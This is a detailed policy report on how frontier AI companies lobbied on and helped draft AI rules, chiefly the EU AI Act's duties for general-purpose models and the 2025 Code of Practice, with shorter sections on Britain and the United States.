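# How frontier AI companies take part in making AI rules in the EU, the UK and elsewhere

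## The companies, the rules and the ways companies take part

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and act as agents inside other products. Since about 2021 governments have been writing rules for AI, and these companies have helped shape many of them. They lobby legislators, join drafting groups and standards committees, sign pledges at summits and let government testers examine their models. People disagree about whether this makes the rules better informed or just weaker, and their answers often depend on the kind of rule and involvement they have in mind.

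Seven companies come up often, and six of them are American. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google and Meta in Silicon Valley, and Microsoft near Seattle. The sixth is xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Mistral, the only European company, is based in Paris. China also has strong developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Western companies often point to them when arguing against strict rules.

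The EU's rules on frontier AI therefore apply mostly to foreign companies. The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to a guide to the law by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A non-EU company must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless it releases the model under an open-source licence.

### Five kinds of rule

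The word "rule" covers arrangements of very different force. The five kinds below run roughly from the most binding to the least.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes the text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, amend and adopt it. Public authorities then enforce it, subject to review by the courts. A company that breaks it risks a fine or, in serious cases, losing access to the market. Companies have no vote at any stage, so they can influence a statute only by persuading those who do.

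A co-regulatory code sets out how to meet duties imposed by law, and the regulated companies take part in drawing it up. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote with input from companies and others. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the legal duties apply either way. The Commission's AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models, checks whether signatories keep to the Code. Breaking it carries no separate fine, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest way of showing that it obeys the law, and the fines in the law still apply.

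Technical standards come from standards bodies, whose committees draw many of their members from industry. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it, but those that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Code ranks above standards here because companies sign it by name and the AI Office then monitors them. One could argue for the reverse order because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

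A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government. The company writes the text or negotiates it with officials, and no authority enforces it. A company that breaks its promise damages its reputation and may lose goodwill the next time a legislature debates a law. Many of these promises concern a company's safety framework, meaning its policies on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

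The last way companies take part is through model-access agreements, in which a company lets a government institute test a model, often before release. The two sides agree on the terms. If the company pulls out, the institute loses its access and can do little about it. Not all testing depends on a company's consent, however. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

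### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers uses that the law bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Their providers (the companies that develop them) must manage risks, keep logs and arrange for human oversight before they put the system on the market, while deployers (the organisations that use them) have lighter duties. The third level, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, carries transparency duties, so users must be told that they are dealing with a machine or with generated content. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which the Commission estimated at 85% of the total when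 it prepared its proposal, according to a Commission FAQ.

General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because a single model can end up in both a harmless toy and a hiring tool. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that these models were absent from the Act's first draft. Legislators later added a separate set of duties for them, which apply to the model's provider however people use the model.

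Article 53 covers all such providers. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

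Providers of open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model counts as one with systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and reduce EU-wide risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The wording, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, is short and general. It requires protocols "reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify which tests qualify or how much risk is too much. Most of the argument over the Code is about how to fill those gaps.

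The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication). A chip performing a thousand trillion of these every second would need more than 300 years to do that many, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology advances. Companies must report themselves within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

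Article 56 provides for the codes. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page, the AI Office "may invite all providers" of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to take part in drawing one up, while civil society groups, academics and other industry "may support the process". This small difference in wording gives the regulated companies a more direct role in law than the groups invited to support the process. The article also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies that disliked a draft therefore had to consider that they might have less say over the Commission's rules.

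A finished code does not bind companies that don't sign it. They must instead show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, so it must show that it complies on transparency and copyright in some other way.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the market. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

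The maximum fine, set out on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that means €300 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show intent or negligence. When it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the company made in a code, so signing one may lower the fine if the company later breaks the rules.

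The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Regulators apply existing laws, such as those on data protection and medical devices, to AI in their own fields. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with the companies' consent but has no legal power to stop a release. The government wants an international agreement first and a dedicated law later, and plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure the agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world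 on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. On 29 November 2026, the institute's leaders wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, with similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the federal role is in dispute. President Trump's administration wants a single light national framework in place of state rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state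 AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot preempt, or override, state law. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. Their win makes the outcome of the dispute over state rules harder to predict.

The main dates so far:

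| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and launches its testing institute |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans start to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
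| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends model providers its first formal requests for information |
| 30 November 2026 | Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI |
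| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, starts to apply |

### How companies take part, and why governments let them

Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators or officials about the content or timing of a rule, through meetings, letters, position papers or trade associations. The company decides when to lobby and whom to approach, whereas in a consultation the government decides when to ask for views and who receives them. It publishes questions or a draft, anyone may respond, and officials are free to ignore the responses.

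Co-drafting goes further, because participants comment on each successive version of a text. The EU used both methods at once in the summer of 2024. The European Commission (2024) invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups and academics to apply to help draft the Code, and opened a general consultation on the same subject.

In standard-setting, company engineers are members of the committee and help write the text. A commitment is a promise made by the company, and the government's role is mostly to give it a public platform.

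Taking part in rule-making does not show that a company influenced the rules. A company can attend every meeting without getting any of the changes it wants, or stay away and still get what it wants because officials fear that it will withdraw its products. Better evidence of influence is a text that changed in the way a company asked for when no other influential party was asking for the same thing. Such evidence is rare, and without it a charge of regulatory capture (rules that serve the industry at the public's expense) is hard to prove or dismiss.

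Governments involve companies in rulemaking partly because the companies have information that governments lack. At first, only the developer knows how much computation went into a model, what its internal tests found and what went wrong afterwards. Even the 10^25 threshold depends in practice on a figure that the company calculates and reports. The Commission also had to get basic facts about safety incidents from the companies. Uuk relates that in November 2026 it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected.

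The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain also wrote an open letter to EU leaders with two other nonprofits, The Future Society and CeSIA, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The computation threshold, for example, relies on such declarations.

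The companies' best argument for helping to draft the rules is that only people who have run these tests know which of them work, and that a rule written without their help may demand measurements nobody can make. Critics can answer that a regulator may simply require companies to provide the facts, or hire independent experts, without letting an interested party influence the wording. That answer was weaker in 2024, when the AI Office was convening the Code's drafters and could not compel anyone to reply, a power it now has. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission also adopted procedures for evaluating models itself, including through the programming interfaces that customers use. Until it does so regularly, much of what it knows about a model will still come from the provider.

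## Lobbying lawmakers: the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, 2021 to 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Parliament held its final vote in March 2024. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators wrote all of them while the companies that make such models were lobbying. Journalists and campaigners have since obtained many of these companies' papers, so it is possible to compare what the companies asked for with what the law now requires.

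### Where a company can step in

Companies can start lobbying before there is a bill. The Commission set up an expert group on AI in 2018, published a white paper with options for regulation in February 2020, and invited comments. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) describes the expert group as dominated by industry. The report was written for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Much of what the public knows about lobbying on the Act comes from documents this organisation requested, and those documents are better evidence than the conclusions it draws from them.

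It would also be unwise to read a consultation paper as a record of what a company privately thinks. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) covers 857 submissions to the Commission from February 2020 to April 2021 and, for 348 of them, compares the free text with the same organisation's answers to a questionnaire. Business associations expressed more concern about AI's risks in the texts than in their answers, while public authorities showed a smaller gap or the reverse. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of strategy. A language model scored the texts, and its scores for safety concern had almost no correlation with the questionnaire answers (r = 0.029), so the two may measure different things.

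The Commission's proposal then goes to the Council and Parliament, which work out their positions separately. In the Council, the member state that holds the rotating presidency drafts compromise texts, and officials from the other governments argue over them. A company can approach the presidency, as Microsoft did when it wrote to the Czech government in 2022, or any other national government. In Parliament, members called rapporteurs prepare the position and other members propose amendments. The rapporteurs for the AI Act were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and other members proposed thousands of amendments.

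Finally, negotiators from the three institutions agree on one text in private meetings called trilogues. They work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the draft agreement. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the same format, but with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column and reasons for each change. A small charity would struggle to produce a document this long and detailed.

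Good contacts matter most at this stage because outsiders can't see the drafts. Microsoft sent governments a revised position, dated 13 October 2023, that addressed a plan to put the most capable models in a separate tier. The press reported the plan four days later. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge, which seems likely, although nobody has shown who supplied it.

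### How the public can find out

Lobbyists can enter their budgets, staff and interests in the EU's Transparency Register. Joining is voluntary, though the institutions offer incentives. Over 17,000 organisations are registered, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026).

The digital industry as a whole declared annual EU lobbying spending of €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2023 figure covered 651 companies and associations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). The newest count, in LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), includes only organisations that declare at least €1 million. In May 2026 the 23 from the tech industry together declared €73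 million, 57.8% more than in 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Companies also lobby through associations such as Digital Europe, which raised its budget by €1.2 million in two years, according to Euronews (2025).

These sums cover lobbying on every digital law, including those on privacy and competition, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act. The entries are also unreliable. After LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff obtained corrections worth €47.7 million. All but about €2.5 million of that came from reductions and deletions, which suggests that careless over-reporting is a bigger problem than the campaigners imply. The two groups still think their totals are too low, partly because companies declare a range and the groups count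 its lower end. Some staff figures are also doubtful. One biogas association declared the equivalent of 12 full-time lobbyists on a budget of less than €100,000.

Meeting logs are more useful for tracking lobbying on a single bill. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI logged by Members of the European Parliament between January and mid-October 2023. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and about a tenth were with civil society. The busiest month was March, when the rapporteurs proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven meetings over the period. Senior Commission officials met industry in 84 of their 97 meetings on AI, or about 87%. The Observatory later put that share at 78% for 2023.

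A meeting log lists who met and, at best, a topic. Finding out what a company asked for usually requires a freedom-of-information request. The Commission and national governments must answer these requests, and the Swedish government released the papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent during the trilogues. Individual members of Parliament don't have to answer them, so the public knows a good deal about whom they met but very little about what they were told.

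### Should the developer or the user carry the duties?

The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, since the law dealt only with high-risk uses. General-purpose AI first appeared in a Council draft in November 2021. In 2022 the French presidency proposed that its developers carry out conformity assessments, which are checks before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, some governments welcomed this and others wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the law altogether.

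Most of the lobbying that followed was about who should have to check a high-risk system when one company builds it on another's model. For example, if a software company builds a high-risk tool for sorting job applications on a model it rents from Google, should Google or the software company have to check that the tool doesn't discriminate?

The large developers all said that the company applying a model to a risky use should be responsible for meeting the Act's requirements. Marian Croak, a Google vice president, made this case in April 2022 at a Google-sponsored conference where Benifei also spoke. In a July 2022 paper, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the proposed requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft went further and wrote to the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose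 AI.

Their argument has some force, because a developer can't assess the risk of a use it has never heard of, and most uses of a language model are harmless. But the software company in the example didn't choose the training data, often can't inspect it, and can't retrain the model if it is biased. A hundred customers would each have to look for the same fault, and none of them could fix it at the source. A Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that developers rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing and deployment, so their customers could not easily have done these checks. It would probably be sensible to give each side the duties that only it can carry out, and the Act partly did this by requiring developers to give information to the companies that build on their models.

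### OpenAI's white paper of September 2022

OpenAI took the same side in a seven-page paper that it sent to Commission and Council officials. Perrigo obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and published it in Time (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). In it, OpenAI made four specific requests and supplied replacement wording for two of them.

The first concerned the French draft, which exempted a general-purpose system if its provider had explicitly ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions. A second clause took the exemption away from providers with "sufficient reasons" to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward providers for not studying misuse, since they would then have no reasons to suspect it. It wanted to replace the clause with a requirement to assess misuse periodically and take reasonable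 steps against it. This is a good point about incentives that a regulator could easily have missed. The new wording would also have let OpenAI keep its exemption, as the company more or less acknowledged when it said that it already took such measures.

OpenAI also recommended against an amendment in Parliament's draft report that would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text that people could mistake for a human's. The company pointed out that this would cover GPT-3, its main language model at the time, whatever people used it for. It preferred to rely on a separate article that required disclosure of AI-generated content.

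Under the draft, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system would require a new conformity assessment. OpenAI's third request was to exempt changes that make a system safer, provided that the company had no reason to expect harm from them. If harm did follow, the company would have to reverse the change and go through an assessment before trying again.

OpenAI's last request was to narrow the list of high-risk uses in education and employment. It agreed that software that decides whom to hire belongs on the list, but wanted to exclude tools that help people write job descriptions or exam questions. It proposed limiting the list to uses with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities.

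Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. The text no longer contained the amendment on human-like text or classed general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, when Perrigo showed her the paper. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said that a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions closely matched OpenAI's wishes.

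OpenAI's paper may have contributed to this, but the sequence of events makes it hard to credit the paper with much of it. Six months after officials received it, the rapporteurs proposed classifying text generators such as ChatGPT as high-risk, the outcome OpenAI had tried to prevent. ChatGPT had been released in the meantime, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that its popularity surprised legislators. By the time Parliament retreated from the rapporteurs' proposal, Google and Microsoft had also argued against it, as had conservative members such as Axel Voss, who thought it would cover many harmless activities. Parliament also added a set of duties for "foundation models", then the term for roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models, although Microsoft had said this was unnecessary. Providers would have to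 show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI supported the new category.

The companies then tried to narrow these duties in the trilogues. Google wanted the duties to apply only to the most capable models, and only when someone used those models for high-risk purposes. Microsoft asked lawmakers to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in May that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon took this back.

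### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

By October 2023 the Council was considering two tiers of duties. Under this plan, outside experts would regularly vet the most capable models and independent auditors would check them. Three of the largest member states then objected to the plan.

Italy, France and Germany argued in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that the Act should regulate uses of AI "and not the technology as such". For foundation models, they rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. A European body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later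 if companies repeatedly broke the code and didn't correct themselves. The three governments also opposed having two tiers of rules for foundation models.

Verfassungsblog (2023) dismissed this as a declaration of lofty principles without outside checks or penalties. That is slightly unfair, given the role of the European body and the possibility of later sanctions, but the proposal was far from what Parliament wanted. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act.

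Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes the three governments' position largely to two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral was a few months old and had 22 employees, but its lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As minister he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from American ones. By mid-2023 he was helping to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies called the Act a threat to competitiveness. He also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state act on it the next.

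Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including at least one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's summer retreat. In papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the AI Act should regulate applications rather than models, which became the German government's position.

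This is stronger evidence than anything in the OpenAI case, because the companies had direct access and the governments' position closely followed theirs in content and timing. But France and Germany had reasons of their own to want a domestic AI industry. As early as April 2023, officials in Germany's economy ministry were advising the ministry to raise its profile in AI. A government that already wants a national champion needs little persuading to protect one, and it may seek out the company's advice because it expects to agree with it.

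Some people involved suspected that Mistral was also lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The large American companies lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations, and in February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. The timing gives the suspicion some support, but both companies stood to benefit from lighter rules and could have lobbied for them without any arrangement between them.

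### What the companies got in December 2023

The negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session. Corporate Europe Observatory called it a major victory for large tech companies, because it dropped most of the binding obligations Parliament had wanted and only one existing model, GPT-4, was above the threshold for the stricter duties. In a report for The Information on Parliament's final vote, Huang also wrote that the EU had loosened the rules after pushback from France, Germany and Italy. Both start-ups were satisfied. Mensch described the Act as "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis cited "significant improvements on the finish line".

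The table compares the main requests with the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024, before the Digital Omnibus amended it.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Granted. These models have separate duties |
| Leave out any section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft | Refused. The Act has a chapter on it |
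| Drop the clause that made human-like text high-risk | OpenAI | Granted. Transparency duties apply instead |
| Keep tools that only assist with hiring or exams off the high-risk list | OpenAI | Mostly granted. Article 6 exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions |
| Exempt safety updates from new assessments | OpenAI | Refused in that form. The exemption covers changes that the provider planned for in its first assessment |
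| Remove the role of independent experts | Microsoft | Granted. Providers may evaluate their own models |
| Remove the disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused. Providers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of training content |
| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Refused. The duties also cover chatbots and generated text |
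| Have no separate tier for the most capable models | Google, France, Germany, Italy | Refused. Models with systemic risk carry extra duties |
| Use codes of conduct in place of binding rules, with no sanctions at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly granted. The duties are binding and carry fines, but providers can use a code to show compliance |

The companies lost on copyright and the separate tier, both of which were important to them, so it is difficult to argue that they wrote the law. Their clearest successes were in avoiding outside scrutiny. The Act doesn't require the expert vetting and independent audits that were under discussion in October, and Article 6 lets a company decide for itself whether its product qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk rules. Parliament's lawyers had warned that an earlier version of that exemption left producers "wide room" to make this decision,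 according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and more than a hundred civil society groups objected to it.

Even these successes are hard to credit to any one company, because others had pressed for them too. Uber, Snap and Spotify had also complained about the high-risk categories, and the American government had suggested that experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

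### Is it lobbying if the official asked?

OpenAI defended its white paper by saying that policymakers had requested it. The company told Perrigo that it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had drawn on that experience to comment on the draft.

This argument has some merit. An official who wants to know whether a rule would delay safety updates has to ask someone who releases them. If every reply to such a question counts as lobbying, so does a professor's testimony at a committee's invitation, and officials may become reluctant to ask anyone for information.

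But lobbying means trying to persuade officials, whether or not they asked for a company's views. OpenAI's own efforts may also have helped prompt the invitation. In June 2022, three of its employees visited the Commission to voice their worries about the high-risk category and ask how they could help. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees hadn't explained what good regulation would look like. The white paper explained this three months later.

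OpenAI's paper described how the company screened customers and blocked certain images, which officials could hardly have learned elsewhere. It also proposed new wording that would reduce the company's own obligations, which was lobbying even if the wording was an improvement. Most advice from companies mixes information with lobbying, and officials can't get the information alone. But they can publish the advice and put the same question to people with other interests. The public first saw OpenAI's paper on 20 June 2023, six days after Parliament had voted.

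## Co-drafting: how the EU Code of Practice was written

Companies could only lobby for changes to the AI Act, but they had an official part in drafting the Code of Practice. Among other things, the Code sets out which risks providers of the most capable models should look for, when they should test their models and when they should bring in outsiders.

In this kind of co-regulation, the law still sets the duties and penalties. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. The codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023 came close to self-regulation. Companies could comment on drafts of the Code of Practice, but independent experts wrote them, and the Commission and the member states' representatives had to approve the final version.

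*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that product-safety laws such as the AI Act usually leave this kind of detail to technical standards. The drafters described the Code as a possible bridge until such standards exist. Signing was voluntary, so the Commission needed a text that companies would accept. This gave the companies bargaining power that people answering an ordinary consultation don't have.

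### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office chose 13 people to write the Code, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance.

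Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In each round that followed, the drafters published a text, participants commented in writing, the working groups met, and the chairs decided what to change.

The first draft came out on 14 November, and participants had two weeks to comment. They sent 354 responses. The second followed on 19 December and drew 336 responses by mid-January. The third was due in the week of 17 February but didn't appear until 11 March, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The drafters then missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

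The drafting was quick for such a long document. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that the drafters might not yet have got to the passages that hadn't changed. It is therefore safer to draw conclusions from what they changed than from what they left alone.

The text also got shorter. The safety part had 19 commitments in the second draft, 16 in the third and 10 in the final version, partly because the drafters merged overlapping ones. They dropped the key performance indicators, which were meant to track whether a company was keeping its commitments.

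### Who could talk to the drafters

Much of what the public knows about access to the drafters comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. It draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. It describes the procedure in detail, and several named participants back up its description. It contains much less about what companies told the drafters in private meetings, because other participants never received the minutes.

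The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, so the figure of 1,000 participants presumably counts individuals. Model providers could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Just over 30 companies were reportedly invited, 15 of them American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral took part too.

The other 350 or so organisations had only working-group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an app called Slido and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react with emojis. Some did get to speak. For the November meetings, the chairs planned to hear from a balanced selection of participants, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. But the deadline for requesting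 a speaking slot could fall before participants had seen the document they wanted to speak about.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest, who took part for the human rights group Article 19, said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council couldn't get a list of participants, so she wrote down names from her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. The council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Reporters Without Borders walked out after the third draft because it found nothing concrete in the text to protect access to reliable information, Eunews reported. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), others were happier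 with how many people the AI Office had let in, but found that the speed and the technical knowledge required kept them from contributing much.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations involved, which may have mattered in the plenaries, where votes decided which questions the chairs answered. But the chairs decided what went into the text, without a vote by participants, and developers had far better access to the chairs than anyone else.

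When the investigation came out, a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). That statement is hard to reconcile with the drafters' account, which lists the provider workshops among the main features of the process.

The Commission could have defended the provider workshops better by pointing out that providers have to carry out the measures, and know what a test costs and whether anyone outside the company can run it. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes the first of these workshops, on 23 October 2024, as a chance for the Code's "main addressees" to contribute. Article 56 also didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all, which is why Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. These points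 justify holding workshops for providers, but they don't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes, or why civil society had to wait until March or later for a workshop.

### The consultants

The AI Office also hired consultants to support the drafting: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants handled communications, collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments.

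Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when the firm was already working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, pay it €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

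The main worry is that whoever summarizes the responses, more than 300 for each draft, can make an objection look widespread or eccentric. Nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has advised the European Parliament on conflicts of interest, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict, though he thought they could be a political problem. Wavestone wouldn't say what it had done for the AI Office.

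*GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups said the Commission hadn't responded to their criticism. On 4 June 2025 they announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). The Ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but can't force the Commission to follow them. Participants had submitted their comments on the third draft two months before the announcement, so a finding against the consultants would have come too late to change how anyone summarised those comments.

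### What changed between drafts

Complaints about access matter most if the companies used their access to change the text. The table shows what happened to three provisions that they wanted to remove or soften.

| Provision | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed as a systemic risk | Listed, but only if illegal | Moved to a list of other risks for potential consideration | Not among the four named risks, but fundamental rights are one of the types of risk to consider |
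| Copyright checks on data from third parties | A check before signing a contract | Assurances from the supplier, and sampling if these are insufficient | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the data came from crawlers that respect opt-outs | No such measure |
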